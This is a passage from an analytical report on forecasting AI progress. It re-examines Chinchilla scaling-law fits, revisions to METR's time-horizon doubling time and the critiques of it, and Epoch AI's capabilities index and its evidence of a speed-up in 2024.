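| Besiroglu refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because D is so large. This accounts for most of the poor fit. The rest arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the optimizer, the program that searches for the best coefficients, stopped before it had found the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed.

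The same fault produced the narrow interval. To measure uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the equation to random subsets of their data, but each time the program stopped near where it had started, so the estimates barely varied and looked precise. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.51 with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, about 50 times as wide as the published one. An interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 training runs.

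The refit also brought Hoffmann's equation into line with the other two methods. The original equation implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refitted equation gives about 20, but at 10²⁶ FLOP and above it is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

For a forecaster, the bigger difference is in how much improvement remains. Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

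| Coefficients | Floor (E) | From finite N | From finite D | Predicted loss | Removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 1.69 | 0.0338 | 0.0775 | 1.80 | 0.111 |
| Besiroglu refit | 1.8172 | 0.0323 | 0.0284 | 1.88 | 0.061 |

The predicted losses differ by only about 4%, but the refit leaves little more than half as much removable loss as the printed equation. In the printed equation, 70% of the removable loss comes from limited data, so adding text looks like the obvious way to reduce it, whereas the refit divides it almost evenly between data and model size. If a developer increased both N and D tenfold, the printed equation predicts that the loss would fall by 0.055, and the refit predicts 0.034. For a much smaller model, with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the printed equation instead predicts the higher loss (2.58 against 2.53). A comparison at that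 scale alone would not have shown that the printed equation predicts lower losses for large models.

The refit's estimate of the floor, E, isn't settled either. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five discarded runs back, E rose to 1.89, and the predicted loss for the example became about 1.94. Restoring five runs out of 245 therefore changes the forecast almost as much as the whole correction did. The exponent for the best model size hardly changed, so the advice on how to divide compute is much better established than the amount of loss left to remove.

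The refitted equation also gives a rough estimate of how much compute Kaplan's error wasted. It implies a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher. A model with the best split between parameters and training data could have reached that loss with half the compute, so correcting the split roughly doubled effective compute at that scale. The gain would have been larger at greater scales, because developers who kept following Kaplan's exponent would have moved further from the best split as compute increased.

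### Breaks beyond the data

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's equations both assume that the same exponents hold at every scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation in which the exponent can change. With a single break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

In this equation, y is the error or other measure of performance, x is whatever developers are scaling up, and a is the limit that y approaches. The break is at x = d. The bracket is almost exactly 1 well below the break, so the curve there is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above the break, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The coefficient f sets how gradual the change is.

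This is why a forecaster can't predict a sharp break from earlier data. Suppose c₁ is 1, f is 0.1 and a is zero. Then y is only 0.01% below the unbroken power law at half the scale of the break, which is far too little to detect through ordinary noise. It falls to half what the unbroken law predicts at twice the scale of the break. The coefficients d, c₁ and f have almost no effect on the early data, so no fitting method can recover them from it. A gradual break bends the curve earlier, but a forecaster still has to distinguish a slight bend from noise.

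Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster around 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 runs for each data point, yet they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included points from 720 examples or more.

In other tests, their equation gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best equation led on 14% and 10%. But the fitted points usually already covered the area around a break, so these results show that the equation can follow a bend once it has begun. With one break, the equation also has six coefficients, so Pesaran and Timmermann's rule of two or three observations per coefficient requires 12 to 18 data points, more than forecasters usually have soon after a change.

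Some bends come from how the experiments were run. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their results, with lines fitted to the small, middle and large runs giving different predictions. They did not correct for it and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size. Porian and colleagues found that their loss curve extrapolated well when they tuned the training settings for every model size, and poorly otherwise. A bend in a loss curve may therefore come only from poorly tuned small models.

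### From loss to task performance

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear pattern.

Small changes in method could also change the pattern. Researchers who compare models trained on different text have to measure loss on a common text, and Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of that text can reverse which training data looks better. They also compared two studies directly on ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores in one study went up and down as loss fell, while scores in the other followed a clean trend. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no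 questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Other research finds a closer link between loss and capability under stricter conditions. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that a model's loss on test tasks follows its training loss along a power law, and that which power law it follows depends mostly on the pretraining data (the text used in initial training). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, describes loss as a good guide to capability when the pretraining data stays fixed, even if developers change the model's size, design or way of splitting text into tokens.

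These findings can be reconciled. If two models with the same loss perform equally well, loss is a good summary of capability, but the curve connecting loss to a task score can still jump at a loss that no model has reached, and a forecaster would have no way to predict the jump. Lourie's result also concerns individual tasks, many of them hard for small models, and averaging over many tasks would probably smooth out some of the irregularity.

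Loss predicts task performance best when the training data stays the same, which is rare from one generation of frontier models to the next. A forecaster who starts from a scaling law needs a second, less certain step to predict task performance from loss. This uncertainty also complicates proposals to limit AI development by setting a threshold for a model's loss.

### What has replaced the old fits

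Chinchilla's conclusion that model size and data should grow together has held up better than its published equation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the conclusion under changes to the analysis. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 is obsolete. For calculating a loss from the Hoffmann data, the Besiroglu coefficients and their standard errors are the better choice.

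Fitting practice has changed too. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters and all compute, and including a floor such as E in any equation for loss. Kaplan's equation had no floor, which is partly why its exponent for loss against compute was only 0.057, compared with 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla's. Kaplan's exponent applies to the total loss, while Chinchilla's applies only to the loss above the floor. Porian and colleagues recommend tuning the training settings at each model size, especially for small models.

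The parabola method, still among the most widely used, is also biased. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias appears even on artificial data with no noise. A parabola is symmetrical, but loss usually rises at different rates on either side of the best model size, so the lowest point of the parabola falls in the wrong place. Applied to published data for Meta's Llama 3, the method underestimates the best model size, an error equivalent to 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. Fitting the full equation went wrong in 2022, but it largely avoids this bias and is the better method when researchers do it properly.

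The equation itself may also be revised. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. On one large set of training runs, Chinchilla's form explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The new form roughly halved the error inside the range but was hardly better far outside it. When both equations were fitted to only a restricted selection of the runs, the new one's error far outside the range was about a sixth of Chinchilla's. The new form may therefore help most when researchers can run only a few experiments.

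*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss with a given amount of training compute. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. A forecaster can therefore no longer infer a model's training compute from its size by assuming Chinchilla's ratio.

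## METR's time horizon: a doubling time revised from seven months to under four

Since 2025, many forecasters have extrapolated METR's time horizon instead of a loss curve, which avoids the uncertain step of predicting task performance from loss. METR first estimated the horizon's doubling time at about seven months. Twenty months later, in November 2026, it estimated about 3.6 months. Part of the drop came from better models and the rest from changes to the test.

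### From test results to a doubling time

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate.) If a task has no successful times, a researcher estimates its length.

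An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The coefficient β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

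Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. A curve with h at two hours and β at 1 fits all three results exactly, so the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is half an hour. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter: the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

Even when a task's length matches a model's 50% horizon, the model's chance of success on it can be far from 50%. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

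The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were at the frontier when they came out. Suppose the two-hour model came out six months after a model with a one-hour horizon and six months before one with an eight-hour horizon. The three horizons are 0, 1 and 3 doublings from one hour. The best-fitting line rises by 0.25 doublings a month, so the horizon doubles every four months.

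### The revisions

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, raised the possibility of a faster pace since 2024, based on only six models. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, compared with 210 days historically. He had seen reasonable arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning would lead to eight-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

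In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to run, and some had never been close enough to the frontier to affect the trend.

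| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Only the starting date changes within a column, so the fall in doubling time there reflects the models. Across a row, the main change is the test, although the two sets of models also differ slightly. The doubling time in the top row barely changes, partly because METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and had to reuse their old estimates.

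On the old tasks, the time horizon doubled 1.9 times a year over the whole period and 3.4 times a year from 2024 onward. The new tasks raise the second figure to 4.1. By this count, about two-thirds of the increase from 1.9 to 4.1 comes from faster progress among recent models and one-third from the changed test. This split probably overstates the share due to faster progress, because 2024 became a natural starting date only after the trend seemed to steepen then. Epoch AI has formally tested the series for a break in the trend.

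The changed test made the trend line steeper partly by lowering older models' scores. On the old tasks, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a gap of 5.7 doublings. On the new tasks, the horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, a gap of 6.5 doublings. The lower estimate for GPT-4 accounts for four-fifths of the increase in the gap. If GPT-5 replaces Claude Opus 4.5 in the comparison, that share falls to about half.

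The new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems. As METR points out, that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

The change of software probably mattered little. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes. On the old tasks, however, METR found that both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria, and GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with one program and 6.0 with the other.

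METR's curve fitting also made its January doubling times slightly too short. Until March 2026, the procedure penalised steep curves, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction was small compared with the trend, since even a 20% cut to the newest horizons is only a third of a doubling.

The November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, across the old and new suites. This is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 but longer than its figure for models since 2024. The new estimate supports the faster pace but does not show that progress sped up again during 2026.

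The revision makes a large difference to forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a horizon of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. Models would get there in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR's original trend line had put a one-month horizon in 2030.

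### A shortage of hard tasks

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and none of the tasks takes a person much more than 30 hours, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (He was apparently using the figure from before the March correction.) Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but this apparent sharp acceleration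 could have been mostly noise.

With so little evidence from long tasks, results on easy tasks can affect the estimate in unexpected ways. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. A few failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but lengthens the 80% horizon. In this test, the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

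METR also tried other reasonable curves. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope, β, for all models. METR apparently does not have enough tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, Claude Mythos Preview scored roughly 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above that point unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement that followed, including a post on X suggesting that AI was "taking off".

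Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR will therefore probably have to rely on estimated lengths for most very long tasks, as it already does for 26 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more.

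### Work that needs judgment

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train AI systems on similar tasks, so the systems may be better at them than at work whose quality is hard to check. The November update included tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations clearly useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

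Internal data from OpenAI show a similar gap. The company's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, several months after Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on METR's suite. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

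The growth rate in these data looks much closer to METR's. In March, agents' success rate was ten percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. If it was another ten points higher on one-to-two-hour tasks, agents would have completed about a third of those in March, roughly the same share as they completed of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. That would be two doublings of task length in seven months. The calculation is crude and depends on one company's estimates, but it suggests that messier work greatly shortens the horizon without slowing its growth much.

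Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees about the growth. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine for Google's, while extrapolations from METR's chart give figures more than 30 times as high. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, but agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. If so, the trend at 50% success is a poor guide to what people can safely delegate.

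Part of the gap in level arises because METR times contractors who lack background knowledge of each task, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code. Naam cites estimates that this alone could account for a factor of ten.

### Witkin's critique

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A METR (2026) note on the limits of time horizons, written by one of the original paper's main authors, discusses many of the same issues without mentioning Witkin.

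Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. In the original paper, METR scored them for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions or costly mistakes, and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that horizons vary enormously between fields, with those for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. But it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined. METR's defence of the trend is reasonable, but it concedes most of Witkin's point about how long the horizons are.

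He also suspects that models have seen the answers. Most of the tasks come from a set called HCAST, and he matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the benchmark to their published descriptions. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. METR later checked this by dropping every public task, about 15% of the January suite. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, in either direction. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40% to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain the trend, but this is another case where a few tasks greatly changed an estimate at the top of the range.

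Witkin's objection to the human times is harder to dismiss. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Three people can't represent software engineers in general. METR's author replies that random errors in the times had minimal effect on the results because the tasks range so widely in length. That answers the complaint about small numbers but not the one about a skewed sample, and the author concedes that top engineers would be faster.

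Finally, Witkin objects that METR paid these people by the hour, which rewarded slow work. He also says it paid bonuses for speed. Someone on $100 an hour, doing a task that took people four hours on average, would earn another $100 by taking an extra hour but could lose a $400 bonus for being fastest. It isn't obvious which incentive was stronger. If hourly pay did slow everyone by the same proportion, it would have lengthened every horizon without changing the doubling time.

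### Errors that change the slope

If people needed twice as long for every task as METR recorded, the horizons in the earlier example would be two, four and sixteen hours instead of one, two and eight, but the doubling time would still be four months.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found that doubling times were much more robust than the horizons themselves. It also counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Including them lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR's author had expected such an increase but excluded the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

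If METR had instead overestimated only the longest tasks in the earlier example, so that the third model's true horizon was four hours rather than eight, the doubling time would be six months rather than four.

METR's author argues that this kind of error has a limited effect because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the newest horizons were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would remove one doubling in 13 and lengthen the doubling time by about 8%. The correction matters more for the recent trend, because only 6.5 doublings separate GPT-4 from Claude Opus 4.5. It would raise January's post-2023 figure from 131 days to about 155, removing most of the apparent effect of the new tasks.

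Such an overestimate is plausible. For tasks with both an estimated length and a human time, 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. This cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so the trend line became less steep. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

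ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people timed the harder tasks. If so, this bias would have the opposite effect. The newest models' measured horizons would be too short, and true progress would be faster than the published trend. He has asked METR for the data that would settle the question.

The nearly flat stretch of difficulty that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also distort the slope. Frontier models crossed it around 2024, when the trend seemed to speed up. GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. Some of the 2024 speed-up may therefore come from the flat stretch in the scale. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in a year, doubling every 3.3 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is five hours, the bottom of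 its interval, the doubling time over that year was 5.2 months, still well below seven.

A well-measured slope for past models doesn't determine how the trend will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable trend shapes to the January data. All four fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

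## Epoch AI's search for a speed-up in 2024

METR measures time horizons on one suite of mostly software tasks, so a speed-up in its trend could be peculiar to those tasks. Epoch AI looked for the same speed-up in its own capabilities index, which draws on dozens of benchmarks, and later in two narrower measures.

### How the index puts different tests on one scale

The ECI uses an equation from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues apply it to models and benchmarks:

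score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different steepness (α). α is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. For a model's score to rise from 20% to 80%, its capability has to increase by about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 points on WeirdML.

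Suppose a researcher knows these numbers for ARC-AGI but not for WeirdML, and has results for four models.

| Model | ARC-AGI score | WeirdML score | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25% | 39% | 140.2 |
| Q | 72% | 59% | 149.9 |
| R | 50% | not tested | 145.4 |
| S | not tested | 70% | 155.7 |

Rearranging the equation gives C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α, so the ARC-AGI scores are enough to place P, Q and R. P and Q also took WeirdML, so the researcher can use them to calibrate that test. From P to Q, capability rises by 9.7 points and ln(score / (1 − score)) on WeirdML rises by 0.81, so WeirdML's α is about 0.083. A WeirdML score of 50% would correspond to a capability of 145.5. S scored 70% on WeirdML, which puts its capability at 155.7, about ten points above R's, although R and S never took the same test.

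Nobody knows a benchmark's numbers beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated the values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, choosing those that minimized the squared errors. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They did not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not force capability to rise smoothly over time.

The units are arbitrary, because doubling every C and D while halving every α would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper slope means faster progress. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

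### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI's first analysis covered models released up to December 2025. It relaxed its usual data requirements so that it could go back to December 2021, which gave it 149 models, 17 of which set a new record on release. It fitted two straight lines to those 17, required the lines to meet, and tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point. The best fit came from 8 April 2024. Before that date, the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year, 1.85 times as fast.

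At five points per doubling, those rates would mean a time horizon that doubled every seven months and then every four. The conversion comes from lining up Epoch AI's series with METR's, so the apparent match with METR's figures is not independent confirmation. When Epoch AI ran the same search on METR's data, it found a smaller and later speed-up, of 40% in October 2024.

The two-piece line fit better than a single line by 3.4 points on the BIC, with the break date counted as a coefficient, and did so in about 80% of resampled datasets. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the break date is March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence that a speed-up happened is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size or date.

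The old trend is less well supported than the new one. Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before the break, and four of those appeared between December 2021 and March 2022, when benchmark results were sparse. Gopher's score of 104, for example, has an interval from 82 to 110. The index gained about eight points a year from Google's GLaM in December 2021 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but only four a year if the old trend starts with GPT-3.5, released three months after GLaM. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not change its conclusions substantially, but the exact ratio between the old and new rates depends on where the old trend starts.

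### How soon a doubling of pace would show

Ho and colleagues had already tested how quickly this kind of search could detect a speed-up as it happened, using simulations in which the pace of progress suddenly multiplies. In their example settings, 60 models come out each year, and each has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The models' true capabilities scatter around the trend by about a month's worth of progress. They estimated capabilities from the simulated scores, fitted a line with one break to the frontier models, and declared a speed-up if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

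With moderate noise, the researchers detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time more than any other factor. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold speed-up was detected hardly any sooner than a doubling.

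The method is this fast because it allows many false alarms. In simulations with no speed-up, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The forecaster in the earlier detection example accepted only a 5% risk of a false alarm, and after 16 months still had less than an even chance of finding the break. If a forecaster initially puts the chance that the pace has doubled at 10%, an alarm raises it to only about 23%, even if the method never misses a real doubling.

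A short public summary by Epoch AI gives the detection time without the false-alarm rate, which makes the method sound much more dependable than it is. In the paper, Ho and colleagues describe the method as a way to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation. The simulations also used normally distributed noise, but the scatter in the real data failed several tests for normality.

The same method, applied to the historical data, put the break in April 2024 and the speed-up at 1.95 times. This was just below the chosen twofold threshold, so the method would not have flagged the one speed-up that may really have happened.

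### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a break may fit better than a straight line because the trend broke, or because it was curving upwards all along. The first analysis did not try any smooth curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight candidate fits.

| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays constant |
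| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump and then continue at a new rate |
| Straight line with at most one break | May change once, if the BIC favours a break |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises at a rate that depends on a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
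| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from the second version of WeirdML. Because the time horizon was on a logarithmic scale, an exponential curve fitted to it means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which works like the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues but adds one observation at a time, then refits and predicts again. For the ECI, the first fit used models released up to June 2024. Epoch AI measured errors over several periods but decided in advance to rank the curves by their typical error over the six months after each fit.

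With so few models, one unusual release could determine which curve performed best. Epoch AI therefore dropped each observation in turn and checked whether the ranking changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. This is a rough stability check, not a formal significance test. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another interpolated between record-setters day by day so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

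The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Cross-validation tests a curve's coefficients on new data, but it can't correct for hindsight in the choice of curves. Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate line to them.

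### Why the growth rate stayed uncertain

On each of the three measures, several other accelerating curves fit the data about as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

Suppose an index gains 8 points in 2023. In one scenario, the pace jumps to 15 points a year in April 2024 and stays there. In another, the annual gain rises by 3.5 points each year, to 11.5 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. At the end of 2025, the two scenarios are less than two points apart, while the interval for a single new model's score can easily be eight points wide. Over the next three years, however, the index gains 45 points in the first scenario and 66 in the second. That 21-point difference corresponds to about four doublings of the time horizon.

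Later data slightly favour the steady version. In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning ones. The pace was 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the pace had been rising as in the second version, it should have been about three points a year higher in the later period. This check is weak, though, because Claude Fable 5's score of 162 has an interval from 159 to 166, which is consistent with a later pace of 11 to 19 points a year. The trend line reaches 170 at the end of 2026, and the 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model at that date is 166 to 176.

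The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, fields that developers have deliberately worked on. The concern about METR's computer-scored tasks therefore applies to all three, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose quality is harder to check.

The WeirdML result suggests that the speed-up could be narrower still. WeirdML is a programming test that a computer can score, so reinforcement learning ought to have sped up progress on it too. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If that is right, progress may have sped up mainly in the settings that developers trained for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so Epoch AI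 could easily have missed a real change.

### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI attributes the speed-up to reasoning models, a term it uses loosely for several changes. Developers did more reinforcement learning after the initial training, models began to write out their reasoning at length, and developers used more compute on each answer. Because these changes arrived within a few months of each other, a trend line can't separate their effects.

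The dates don't fit this explanation neatly. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. The 90% interval for the break ends in August. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that the faster trend began when people were saying pretraining was hitting a wall.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from the method. The first analysis required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. In the later data from Epoch AI, the line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models and rises 7.8 points a year faster. The two lines cross in February 2024 if they are extended backwards. So if there was a jump in September, a method that doesn't allow for jumps could date the break several months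 too early.

However, non-reasoning models seem to have sped up as well. The best non-reasoning score on the index rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by another 11 points by the release of GPT-4.5 a year later. The average of six points a year doesn't show this change. Developers may have found better training data, or they may have started to use reinforcement learning heavily for programming and mathematics before they released any model that reasoned at length. Some observers suspected such use of reinforcement learning because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, was so good at programming.

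GPT-4's unusually long lead could be a more mundane explanation for the flat year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and led the ECI for about a year. No later model has led for much more than three months, and the median lead has been about seven weeks. When one model comes out far ahead of the trend, the record stays flat until competitors catch up, and ordinary progress then looks like a speed-up. This would explain why the break falls so close to the release of Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead. It doesn't explain why the index kept rising by 14 or 15 points a year long after competitors had caught up. GPT-4's early lead and the jump in September may together explain the April date, but the new training methods are the most plausible cause of the sustained pace.

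### A flaw that both series may share

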